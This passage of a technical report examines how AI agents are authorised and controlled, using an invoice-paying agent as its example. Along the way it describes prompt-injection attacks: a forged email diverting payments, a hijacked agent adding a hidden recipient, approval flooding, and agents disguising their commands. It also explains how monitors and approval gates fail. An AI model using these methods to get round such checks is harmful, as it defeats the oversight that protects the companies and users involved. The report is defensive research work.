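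  "context": { "invoice": "2041", "paid": false,
               "time": "2026-10-07T09:02:00Z" }
}
```

The model chose the amount, payee and invoice number, so an attacker who hijacks the model controls them too. The rule allows for this by comparing them with records the agent can't change. The other facts have to come from sources outside the agent's control, so the ledger supplies the payment status and the enforcement point's own clock supplies the time. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) also has the platform attach the agent's identity outside the arguments the agent writes, so that an agent can't pose as another with a more permissive policy.

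The decision point looks up the rules for this agent and this action. In Progent, rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and a call that matches no rule is blocked. All four conditions hold here, so the answer is "permit", and the enforcement point sends the payment using a bank credential that the agent never handles. The enforcement point must reserve invoice 2041 in the same step as the check.

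The same rule gives these answers to other proposals:

| Proposed action | Kind of action | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay invoice 2041 again under its new number, 2057 | Unintended, and permitted before the rule | Deny: the number isn't on the list |
| Pay invoice 2042 into the account from the forged email | Induced by an outsider, and permitted before the rule | Deny: wrong payee |
| Raise the agent's own payment limit | Outside the agent's permissions | Deny: no rule allows it |
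| Pay invoice 2043 at 10:30, after the company has disputed it | Unintended | Permit |

The rule reliably stops the attempt to raise the limit. It stops the diverted payment unless the attacker can also change the supplier's record. It stops the duplicate only because the manager named the invoices. If she had said "pay whatever we owe", a program would have had to compile the list, and if it had used the mailbox, it would have included 2057. The rule allows the disputed invoice because nobody wrote a condition about disputes.

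### Refusals, delays and failures

The check designed by Millstone and colleagues can permit, deny or defer a call. A deferred call waits where the agent can't reach it, and nothing goes to the service. If no decision arrives in time, the call is denied. The Authorization API can return only true or false, so a company that wants to hold a payment has to return false and use the optional extra fields to explain that an approval would change the answer.

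The enforcement point may also alter a call it permits. If the agent asks for every invoice in the ledger, the enforcement point can narrow the query to one supplier, then remove bank details from the reply before it reaches the model. Altering a write is riskier than altering a read. Millstone and colleagues let their software drop a field only if its absence leaves the stored value unchanged, and reduce a number only where someone has declared that lower means more restrictive. Cutting a 12,500-dollar payment to 10,000 dollars would satisfy a payment limit but leave the bill part-paid, so refusing the payment seems better.

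After a refusal, Progent by default tells the agent why the call failed and suggests trying other tools or arguments. This helps an honest agent finish its task. Millstone and colleagues return only a failure, without naming the policy, because an explanation could help an attacker work out the rules. For the forged email, an explanation would do little harm, since knowing that the payee must match the company's records doesn't let the attacker change those records. It would do more harm if the rule contained a secret threshold.

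The decision point sometimes can't return a decision, for instance because it is offline or the ledger doesn't respond. In Millstone and colleagues' approach, the software refuses the call whenever it fails to establish identity, load the policy or evaluate it. A fault in the check therefore blocks genuine payments too. In accounting, wrongly blocking an action is usually less harmful than wrongly allowing one, but that might not be true in a hospital.

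A timeout after the payment request has been sent is different, because the bank may already have paid. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, mark such an operation as indeterminate and query the provider using the original identifier. Retries keep the same identifier, so a new order number doesn't create a new entitlement. Switching to another payment tool, which Zhou and Zhang describe, could still get around this.

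### Standards that carry the limits

The rule's limits can travel in the agent's token. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published in 2023 as RFC 9396, lets the client request structured details instead of a bare scope:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "payee": "account-ending-7731",
  "amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "1400.00" },
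  "invoices": ["2041", "2042", "2043"]
}]
```

RFC 9396 makes only the type field compulsory. Whoever runs the payment service defines the other fields that a type needs, and the authorisation server must reject a type it doesn't know. These fields let the manager see the payee and amount when she approves the grant. The RFC has no general way to check whether one set of details is narrower than another, because that depends on what the fields mean. Millstone and colleagues add that finer tokens help only if the authorisation server knows the agent's assignment and every service behind it enforces the details. The token also can't record that invoice 2041 was paid after the server issued the token.

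At this point, the payment service can combine the token's limits with the current ledger and send the result to a decision point through AuthZEN's interface. A single message can cover several actions, such as all three payments. The interface standardises requests and responses but leaves the policy to each company, so two decision points that both follow it can return opposite decisions on the same request.

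Next Generation Access Control, an American national standard that grew out of NIST's Policy Machine research, is a way of writing the policy itself. An administrator arranges users and resources in a graph of nested groups, then links user groups to resource groups and specifies which operations each link allows. In the invoice case, the agent belongs to "invoice payers", invoice 2041 belongs to "approved invoices", and a link between the two groups allows payment. If several policies cover the invoice, each must contain such a link.

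The standard also has obligations, which change the graph in response to events. After the agent pays invoice 2041, an obligation can remove the invoice from "approved invoices", so a second request to pay it fails because the link is gone. The policy can therefore take earlier actions into account, which is not possible when each call is checked in isolation. Groups are less suited to arithmetic, so the company would probably check the amount with a separate rule.

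A capability token that its holder can only narrow addresses delegation. Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, do this with a chain of authentication codes. The service has a secret key *k* and issues a token with the identifier *id* and the code

*t*<sub>0</sub> = MAC(*k*, *id*)

Any holder can add a condition *c*<sub>1</sub> by replacing the code with

*t*<sub>1</sub> = MAC(*t*<sub>0</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub>)

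and so on for further conditions. The service, which knows *k*, recomputes the chain and accepts the token only if the final code matches and every condition holds. A holder who has only *t*<sub>1</sub> can't recover *t*<sub>0</sub>, so it can't remove *c*<sub>1</sub>. The accounts agent could add "invoice 2041 only" and pass the result to the payment agent without contacting the authorisation server. Authority then shrinks at each step by construction, whereas under ordinary token exchange the company has to write that rule itself. But a condition that allows one payment doesn't stop two copies of the token from each making one, so the service still needs a shared record of payments.

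*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same principle to coding agents. Its software sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any of the code, and sub-agents can only derive their authority from that ceiling. The delegating agent proposes how much authority to pass on, so a careless agent may still give a sub-agent more than it needs within the ceiling.

The Agent Control Standard is much less settled than any of these. Version 0.1 entered public preview in September 2026 and its wording can still change, so a company that builds on it will probably have to revise its work. Despite its name, the standard doesn't have the standing of a published RFC or an American national standard.

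### Policies that people write

None of these formats determines what the policy should allow. Someone or something has to supply the payee, the amount and the list of invoices, and the research systems differ mainly in where they get this information.

In the design by Millstone and colleagues, who work at the data company Redpanda, people write everything. The owner of a data source sets the most that any agent may do with it. Whoever deploys an agent can restrict it further but can't restore anything the owner withheld:

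*allowed by both policies* ⊆ *allowed by the owner's policy*

They prove that this holds and that the order of the rules makes no difference. The proof assumes that every call goes through the check and that someone has correctly described each tool's fields.

The tests covered 71 tasks, four models and 3,621 trials in simulated copies of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. A trial counted as a security failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer or a forbidden change took effect. When agents had only written instructions about handling data, 57.6 percent of trials failed, compared with 0.2 percent with the check added. If each family of related scenarios is given equal weight, the reduction is 41.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9.

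Most of these failures exposed data rather than involving unauthorised actions. Forbidden changes occurred in 5.5 percent of trials with instructions alone and in none with the check. This smaller drop is the better guide for a payment agent. Instructions mostly changed what the agents said. They cut exact disclosures in final answers from 27.5 to 3.7 percent, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1 percent of trials, compared with 55.1 percent without instructions.

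Refusing bad calls alone wouldn't have achieved the headline result either. In a further test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, controls over calls, queries and whole records protected 46.7 percent of trials. Protection reached 100 percent only when the controls also removed or masked fields, restricted which fields the agent could change and masked sensitive patterns in text.

The share of tasks that agents completed fell from 79.1 to 60.9 percent. Part of the fall was deliberate, because the policy was meant to deny or hold 12 of the 71 tasks and the scoring counted them as unfinished. Agents completed 90.0 percent of trials on the five tasks where the policy didn't change the exchange, and 71.7 percent on the 54 where it did. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often the check would obstruct ordinary work. The check makes no additional model calls, but Millstone and colleagues don't claim that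 it causes no delay.

The check also couldn't control what agents inferred. Four answers contained a protected email address that the model had never received. The agents had worked it out from a name and the company's usual address format. Another agent counted how many records matched successive guesses about a hidden address. Each query was allowed, but the counts together revealed part of the address.

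### Policies taken from the request or the plan

A general policy can't contain the three invoice numbers, which appear only in the manager's request. The request is also safer to rely on than the mailbox, where an outsider can plant text. For this reason, *Authority Is Not a String* fixes its ceiling before any outside text is available. The invoice agent would similarly set the payee and the list before opening the first email.

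*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes another system, PAuth, which divides a request in ordinary language into parts and derives limits from each. The paper warns that the division can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. A prompt can be manipulated even when the user is honest, since people paste emails and web pages into their requests.

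Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the agent's own plan, which they don't trust. MiniScope works out the smallest set of OAuth scopes that would allow the planned calls, asks the user to approve any she hasn't already granted, and then checks every call against them. To find the set, it gives each scope *s* a variable *x<sub>s</sub>*, equal to 1 if it selects the scope and 0 if not, and minimises

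∑ *cost*(*s*) × *x<sub>s</sub>*

on the condition that at least one selected scope covers each planned call. A search is necessary because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, more than one scope can authorise 24 of the 37 operations.

The method weights each scope by the number of operations it allows. This is convenient, but a scope with one operation that sends money may be more dangerous than a scope with twenty that read calendars. The method accepts other weights if someone supplies them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set is unique. Two sets can each be minimal without either containing the other, and choosing between them then requires judging which access matters more.

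The tests used requests that a language model wrote for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. MiniScope added 1 to 6 percent to the running time, not counting the time users take to answer. When models chose the scopes instead, the leading commercial models found the smallest set in 70 to 83 percent of cases, and the open models in 20 to 34 percent. Zhu and colleagues also applied their method to commercial products and found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when its advertised functions needed 32. The extra access included deleting emails.

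The tests measured the size of the grant, but not attacks or lost tasks. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm between 18 and 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious she was. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't protect against a different call within the same scope. It would stop an agent with read-only access from deleting the mailbox, but if the manager had approved payments, it would let the agent pay the account in the forged email.

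### Policies that a model writes

Progent has a language model write the rule, but uses ordinary software to enforce it. For the invoice task, it would work as follows.

1. Before the agent starts, the policy model reads the manager's request and the list of tools. It writes rules that name the permitted tools and limit their arguments.
2. Ordinary software checks every call against those rules.
3. After a call, the policy model decides whether the rules might need an update, without looking at the result. Only then does it read the result and propose new rules.
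4. A solver, a program that can prove statements in logic, compares the old and new rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the solver tests whether *A*(*P*<sub>new</sub>) ⊆ *A*(*P*<sub>old</sub>).
5. If so, the new rules take effect. If they would allow any additional call, the update needs approval.

Injected text can mislead the policy model in step 3, but it can't widen the agent's permissions without anyone's knowledge. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. The solver proves only that new rules are no wider than the old ones. If the first policy allowed payments to any account, every later policy could allow them too.

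On AgentDojo, the test framework that CAISI used for its hijacking tests, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On Agent Security Bench, a second framework with ten kinds of agent, it reduced that share from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Shi and colleagues report that the agents' success on legitimate tasks stayed about the same. They did not measure delay, although Progent makes extra model calls to write and update its rules.

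The main tests approved every proposed expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore came from GPT-4o usually writing good policies and fixed software enforcing them, not from the solver's refusals. The first policy alone, with no updates, reduced the attack rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero, and only 6 percent of updates needed a decision. That result assumes a security-conscious reviewer, so an ordinary employee might do worse.

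Attacks designed to manipulate the updates raised the success rate only slightly, which is encouraging. But CAISI's work on AgentDojo showed that attacks can become much stronger when experts develop them for a particular target. Shi and colleagues also removed two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because Progent doesn't claim to stop actions within the least privilege that a task needs. Paying a duplicate invoice can also fall within that privilege.

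### Authority that changes during the task

The invoice agent might register for an outside service that reads scanned invoices. Registration is free and the agent has permission to register, so the call passes its check. The service then returns a key that also gives write access to the company's ledger. Zhu and Wang argue that permission to acquire something shouldn't automatically include permission to use it.

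In this design, the acquired resource first goes into a vault that the agent can't reach. The software reads the provider's records to find out what the resource can do, and compares this with limits set in advance for the whole task. If the resource is within those limits, the agent receives a handle rather than the key, and each use needs a fresh check. The limits apply to everything the agent has acquired, so four free accounts under different names still count as four. A refund doesn't reduce the count, because a key can keep working after the company gets its money back.

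Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties from eleven assumptions, including that every use passes through the check and that the providers' evidence is authentic. In prepared test cases, the design accepted all 20 safe sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test with Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers, none of 16 unsafe attempts started an unauthorised container. These tests show that the software follows its specification on the prepared cases, but not how often a live agent would try something unsafe or how many useful tasks the design would block. Zhu and Wang also timed the check on a local machine, so their timings exclude the wait for a real provider.

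An agent's authority can also change when it acquires nothing new. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) links an agent's permissions to evidence that it can still be trusted with them. A person sets the maximum permissions, and the software raises or lowers the agent's permissions within that limit. Suppose tests have shown that a trading agent performs well in calm markets. If prices start to swing violently, that evidence no longer applies, and the software might reduce the agent's limits or require approval for each trade, even though nobody has changed the agent or the policy.

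Each change in authority advances a counter. If the software approves an order when the counter is at 41 and the agent's limit then shrinks, the counter moves to 42 and the last check before the trade rejects the old approval. The same method would stop an invoice payment that was approved before a dispute and is still queued.

A score for the model's uncertainty could serve as evidence here, but only if low scores were shown to predict fewer wrong actions. Shajari instead uses conditions such as market volatility and data quality. The system is mainly a design, and its scenario tests cover one simulated trading setting. They test whether the system reduces and restores authority and rejects stale orders. They do not measure whether live agents take fewer unauthorised actions. Shajari does not claim that the method prevents harm in other fields.

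| System | Source of the policy | Unauthorised actions | Completed tasks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Agents Were Angels* (Millstone and colleagues) | People | Security failures 57.6% to 0.2%; forbidden changes 5.5% to 0% | 79.1% to 60.9% | No extra model calls; delay not established |
| MiniScope (Zhu and colleagues) | Agent's plan, with user approval | Not measured | Not measured | 1–6%, without the user's time |
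| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | Model, with a solver checking updates | Attacks 39.9% to 1.0% and 70.3% to 3.9% | About the same | Not evaluated |
| Runtime authorisation (Zhu and Wang) | Preset limits and providers' records | 40 of 40 unsafe test sequences rejected | 20 of 20 safe test sequences accepted | Local timing only |
| Assurance-conditioned authorisation (Shajari) | Preset ceiling, adjusted to evidence | Scenario tests, no rate | No rate | No rate |

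The percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because what counts as a "failure" ranges from a model reading a protected note to a successful bank transfer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed evaluation criteria, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks. No one has published results on all four measures for any of the five systems.

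### Whether a model should judge the purpose

A company could have a language model at the decision point read the invoices, the ledger and the manager's instruction. The model might notice that invoice 2057 lists the same goods as invoice 2041. A rule that checks payee and amount would miss this, and a rule that checks invoice numbers would catch the duplicate only if someone had supplied the right list. People also can't write a separate policy for every request. Progent's results are the best evidence for using a model somewhere in the process, since the policies the model wrote stopped most attacks even when nobody reviewed the updates.

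Millstone and colleagues oppose letting a model make the final decision because, as Dantuluri and Sundi also argue, an attacker can hijack it. Engineers can also thoroughly test a rule written in ordinary software, and sometimes prove what it will do. Millstone and colleagues compared their check with a reviewer model that read the agent's messages. Security failures occurred in 58.6 percent of trials with the reviewer and in none with the check. But the reviewer acted only after the tools had run, by which time the agent had received the data and any changes had taken effect. The comparison shows that reviewing messages is too late, but it did not test a model that judges each call beforehand.

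Models performed less well as judges in other tests. Shi and colleagues found that three detectors trained to recognise injected instructions missed many attacks in AgentDojo and raised many false alarms. In the MiniScope tests, even the leading models chose broader permissions than necessary in a substantial minority of cases, even though there was no attacker and the choice had a correct answer.

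False alarms matter because most payments are legitimate. Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments that all satisfy its rule, and 10 of them are unintended. A hypothetical model that catches 90 percent of the unintended payments and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the others would stop 9 bad payments and about 100 good ones. More than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes, and someone would have to review every refusal.

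How much damage a mistaken judge can do depends on how the company combines it with the rule. If either can permit a payment, an attacker needs to deceive only the model. If both must agree,

*permit* = *rule permits* ∧ *model permits*

then a completely deceived model leaves the company with the protection of the rule alone. Progent separates the two in a similar way, because the policy model can narrow permissions freely but needs approval to widen them. An attacker could still cause trouble by persuading the model to refuse genuine payments, which is a nuisance but doesn't send money to a thief.

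There is therefore a strong case for letting only a deterministic rule permit actions, but the rule itself may be wrong. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that their software would enforce a mistaken policy just as strictly as a good one. Proof that the agent paid only approved invoices is of little use if the wrong invoice was approved. A model that can only refuse or hold a payment may catch some of these mistakes, provided the company can tolerate the false alarms and has someone available to resolve them.

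## Human approval, logging and withdrawal of access

When the company's rule holds a payment, somebody has to release or refuse it. Suppose the agent proposes to pay 1,400 dollars into an account the company has never used, and the finance manager gets a request on her phone. Her answer protects the company only if she can see what the payment really is and nobody can change it after she taps "approve".

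### What the manager sees and what she approves

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some products display only the question "Allow this action?" and that most show the raw command on a single line. Even an expert can't always tell from a raw command what it will do, for instance when it runs a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80, in some cases because users had turned the prompts off. Some reports involved both problems.

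A readable description can still mislead the approver if the agent writes it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, simulated a hijacked agent that emailed a report to the user's boss, as asked, but added a hidden copy to an attacker. The agent's description left out the copy, and all 15 language models acting as approvers approved the request. When trusted software listed the actual recipients instead, all 15 refused. Across a wider set of attacks, the trusted display raised the share that the models caught from 30 to 98 percent. The models also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. All these figures are for language models, not human approvers. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends a similar display, with the runtime's own warning above anything the agent wrote.

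The approval also has to cover one specific payment. European payment rules already require this when people pay online. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code she enters becomes invalid if either changes. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that applies the same idea to agents.

1. The agent sends its proposed payment to the gateway, which runs on a separate computer that the agent can't control.
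2. The gateway writes the payment in a standard form, with the tool, payee, amount, agent and user, and computes a hash of it.
3. The manager's phone shows a card that the gateway has drawn from this standard form. Any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.
4. If she approves, a cryptographic key on her phone signs a value that depends on this payment and no other:

   *signed value* = H(payment hash, approval number, one-time number)

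5. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and sends the payment it stored in step 2. If the agent resubmits the request with a different payee, the hashes differ and nothing happens.

Common developer tools offer less protection. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes and could measure whether eight approval mechanisms tied an approval to a specific action. In four of the eight, someone with access to the paused task or its saved history, or software that ran later, could change the action after approval. In five, restoring an earlier saved state led to two executions from one approval. A careful developer who knows about these gaps can close several of them.

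### Consent fatigue

NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to approve them by reflex, which it calls consent fatigue. It compares this with "bombing" attacks, in which an attacker repeatedly triggers login prompts on a victim's phone until the victim approves one. An agent that asks about everything has the same effect without an attacker, because its user learns to click "allow" to keep the work moving. An attacker who hijacks an agent could also use it to flood the user with requests. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven runtimes, none of which limited the number of requests within a run. Flooding succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time even against their own gateway, though the approver was simulated.

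The load is easy to work out for a company that runs 10,000 tasks of 50 calls each. If every call needs approval, people must answer

10,000 × 50 = 500,000 prompts.

At ten seconds each, that is nearly 1,400 hours of work. One approval per task would mean 10,000 prompts and about 28 hours.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

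If one call in 1,000 is unintended, as in the earlier illustration, the 500,000 prompts contain about 500 unintended calls. Reviewers who performed like the testers would stop 68 of them, or 25 if they performed like testers late in a session. They could well stop fewer, because a duplicate invoice is harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command.

The same experiment tested Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that checks each call before it runs. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. This is evidence for using a model to check actions beforehand, which the comparison by Millstone and colleagues didn't test. But 116 dangerous commands still got through, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless ones the classifier blocked in the experiment. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product, and the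 testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6 percent said they approved by default, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. More than three quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so a company might get better decisions if it asked for approval only for those actions.

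However, asking people for approval less often doesn't guarantee better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

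| Group | Prompts per person | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Approval rate when asked about such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model decides or asks | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The group with its own rules had the weakest protection, mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what they saw. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. Some of the approvals were reasonable, since a traveller may be glad that the agent offers to call the airport even if she never asked it to, and her approval authorises the call.

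### Approving a plan in advance

A company can reduce the number of prompts by having the manager approve a plan for the whole task. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue and keep sensitive information out of prompts. People also seem to engage more with plans, as Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of them, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Many of those rejections may be about the method rather than safety. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people could also add, delete and rewrite steps before the agent began.

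The drawback is that the manager decides before the agent has learned much. A plan to "read the mailbox and pay whatever we owe" doesn't name any invoices, so her approval would also cover the duplicate. If the agent read first, as Zhou and Zhang suggest, she could approve the exact list of payments. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming once at the end. Confirming intermediate steps let them catch an early mistake before it spread.

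An approved plan also restricts an agent only if software enforces it. In the gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues, a user can allow similar actions in future, but every detail must match what she approved, except those she has explicitly allowed to vary within a limit. The permission also has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. For example, the manager could allow three payments of 1,400 dollars each to the supplier's account before noon, and let only the invoice number vary within her list. A payment to another account would need a new approval, whatever reason the agent gave.

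### When a tool asks for more information

Some requests are for information from the manager. The Model Context Protocol calls this elicitation. In form mode, the agent's application displays a form on behalf of a tool and sends the tool whatever she types. This is useful for finding out which of two invoices she meant. If the form requests her bank password and she enters it, both the application and the tool receive it, and either could then log in as her.

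Model Context Protocol (2025) forbids tools to use forms to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. Tools must request these in URL mode, which sends the user to a web page in her browser. Model Context Protocol's *URL mode elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* explains that the secret then bypasses the agent's application. The July 2026 version of the protocol keeps both modes, but an application may support only forms, and a tool may not send it a request in a mode it doesn't support. A tool that follows the rules therefore can't use elicitation to collect a password through a forms-only application.

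A malicious tool can break the rules without the user noticing. Kodathala and colleagues found that the protocol's Python development kit passed a tool's message to the application unchanged, including hidden characters and text that imitated trusted labels. Two payments of very different sizes, to different accounts, produced identical forms. URL mode is also vulnerable because the manager still has to tell whether the web page is genuine.

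### What the log has to record

Once the money has moved, the company may need to establish who was responsible. A log entry that says "accounts-agent paid 1,400 dollars" isn't enough. To connect the payment to the agent, the user, the grant and the policy decision, the company needs records like these:

| Part of the record | Contents for invoice 2041 |
|---|---|
| Agent | The identity of the accounts agent, which copy was running, and any agent that passed it the work |
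| User | The finance manager, and her original instruction |
| Grant | The identifier, scope and expiry time of the token |
| Request | The tool, exact amount, payee and invoice number, and the time |
| Policy decision | "Permit", the version of the rule, and the facts it used, such as the ledger's "unpaid" |
| Approval, if any | Who approved, the card she saw, and her signature |
| Outcome | The bank's confirmation and transaction number |

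The log should record the version of the rule that applied to a payment, because the company may later change the rule and an auditor would otherwise test the old payment against the new rule. The log should hold the token's identifier rather than the token itself, which a thief could copy. The enforcement point should write the entry, because a company can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, disguised their commands.

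The log must also resist later changes. The gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues links each entry to the one before it with a code computed from a secret key, so anyone without the key who alters an old entry breaks the chain. But the company holds the key and could rewrite the whole log, so the chain wouldn't convince an outsider in a dispute between the company and the manager.

Non-repudiation requires evidence that a third party can check even if the person concerned denies the transaction. A signature from the manager's phone meets this standard, because only her phone holds the private key and anyone can verify the signature with the public one. As far as Kodathala and colleagues could tell, none of the ten runtimes produces such a record. The runtimes typically store an approval as an unsigned "yes" that anyone with access to the database could have entered.

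Even a perfect log of valid credentials proves only that the agent had authority to make payments, not that the manager intended a particular one. If a forged email diverts 1,400 dollars under a rule that doesn't check payees, the log will accurately record the right agent, a valid token issued with the manager's consent and the answer "permit".

A signed approval is stronger evidence. It proves that her phone signed the details of this payment, but it proves that she saw them only if the page on her phone displayed them accurately, because the device doesn't show what it signs. And if she had already approved 60 requests that morning, she may have approved this one without reading it. NIST points out that such habits undermine the accountability that approvals are meant to provide. Her original instruction may therefore be the most useful part of the record. If it lists invoices 2041, 2042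 and 2043, she didn't ask for a payment on invoice 2057.

### Withdrawing access

An agent loses access when its token expires or when someone revokes it. Expiry needs no further action, because a service that accepts tokens, such as a payment service, rejects each one after its expiry time. Revocation takes effect only once the service has been notified, and many services check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires.

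Suppose the accounts agent has a five-minute token that expires at 09:05, and the company withdraws its access at 09:01. If the payment service doesn't check with the authorisation server, the token works for another four minutes. The delay can't exceed the token's remaining life, and if withdrawals come at random moments, it averages half the full life. That is two and a half minutes for this token and six months for a key that lasts a year. Checking every call with the server removes most of the delay, but all payments stop when the server is down.

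Work left unfinished when an agent is stopped needs separate treatment. Payments may be queued or already with the bank, and approval requests may still be open on the manager's phone. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends that stopping an agent also withdraw all open approval requests, so that tapping one later has no effect. Four of the five runtimes it tested wait indefinitely for an answer, so a request that isn't withdrawn could stay open long after it is needed.

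Withdrawing access is harder when one agent has delegated it to another. If the company withdraws the accounts agent's authority, the payment agent that received its access from the accounts agent should normally lose it too. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this. Under cascading revocation, the system deletes the withdrawn grant and every grant that depended on it. Under persistent revocation, it deletes only the withdrawn grant and leaves the dependent ones dormant. The payment agent loses access either way, unless someone else has also authorised it. If the company later reinstates the accounts agent, the payment agent regains its access automatically under persistent revocation, perhaps without anyone noticing, whereas under cascading revocation the accounts agent has to delegate it again.

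### What ResidualAuth tested

The September 2026 paper examines what a system must record to make these decisions correctly. For example, the payment agent in one company might have access only through a grant from the accounts agent, while the payment agent in another company has that grant and one directly from the company. Both payment agents can do exactly the same things. If both companies then withdraw the accounts agent's access, the first payment agent must stop, but the second may continue. A list of current permissions would be the same in both cases before the withdrawal, so the system has to record who granted what to whom.

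Choi and colleagues prove how much such a list can conceal. Take *N* agents below the company and let each pass a permission to the next in a chain. Anyone higher in the chain can also grant the permission directly to someone further down. These shortcuts don't change who has access today, but any one of them can decide who keeps access after a withdrawal. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, so at least

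2<sup>*N*(*N* − 1)/2</sup>

different situations look the same in a list of who can currently reach whom. For ten agents, that is 2<sup>45</sup>, or about 35 trillion. Telling them apart takes only 45 bits, one for each shortcut, so storage is no obstacle as long as the system records the right facts.

The experiments tested whether language models could make these decisions. Each test paired two histories that had the same current permissions, withdrawal and final question but opposite correct answers. A model had to get both right to score, so always answering "allow" scored zero. Given a short summary of events, four open-weight models solved 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 pairs. When they also received the correct answer from a trusted source, they solved 15 or 16. These results show that the models can follow an authoritative answer, but don't show that they can work out the answer themselves.

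When GPT-5.6 had to work out the answer from the full history, it solved 30 of 32 pairs. It solved none from the summary, which was inevitable because the summaries in each pair were identical. Models that kept their own notes as events arrived did worse than those given an exact record. Qwen solved 57 of 96 pairs from its notes and 94 from the exact record, and Gemma solved 61 and 88. The exact record would always have fitted within the limit on the notes, so lack of space doesn't explain the gap.

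A final test compared a system that acts on the model's decision with one that checks every proposal against a trusted record. In each system, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions across 128 cases. All eight took effect in the first system and none did in the second. Qwen failed every pair in both systems, so the check didn't improve its judgement.

The study used artificial cases and few models, so the scores don't predict how often a working agent would misjudge a withdrawal. The result supports keeping the record of grants and the final check outside the model. Choi and colleagues did not establish what happens when the trusted record is out of date. If the company withdraws access at 09:01 and the record changes at 09:04, the check will permit payments for three more minutes.

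## What United States federal bodies have done

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, has led the federal work on authorising AI agents. By early December 2026 it had held two public consultations and published ten design principles, but it had not issued the detailed controls it plans for agents. NIST does not regulate companies, so this work does not by itself require them to change anything.

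| Date | Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2025 | NIST proposes control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI systems | No overlay for agents; an outline for predictive AI only |
| January 2026 | CAISI requests information on agent security | Closed on 9 March |
| 5 February 2026 | NCCoE publishes its concept paper on agent identity and authorisation | Comment period closed on 2 April; project still in planning |
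| 17 February 2026 | CAISI launches the AI Agent Standards Initiative | Under way |
| 29 September 2026 | An executive order replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage | In effect at NIST |
| 27 October 2026 | NIST publishes ten design tenets for agent identity | A blog post, with a practice guide to follow |

### What CAISI asked about agent security

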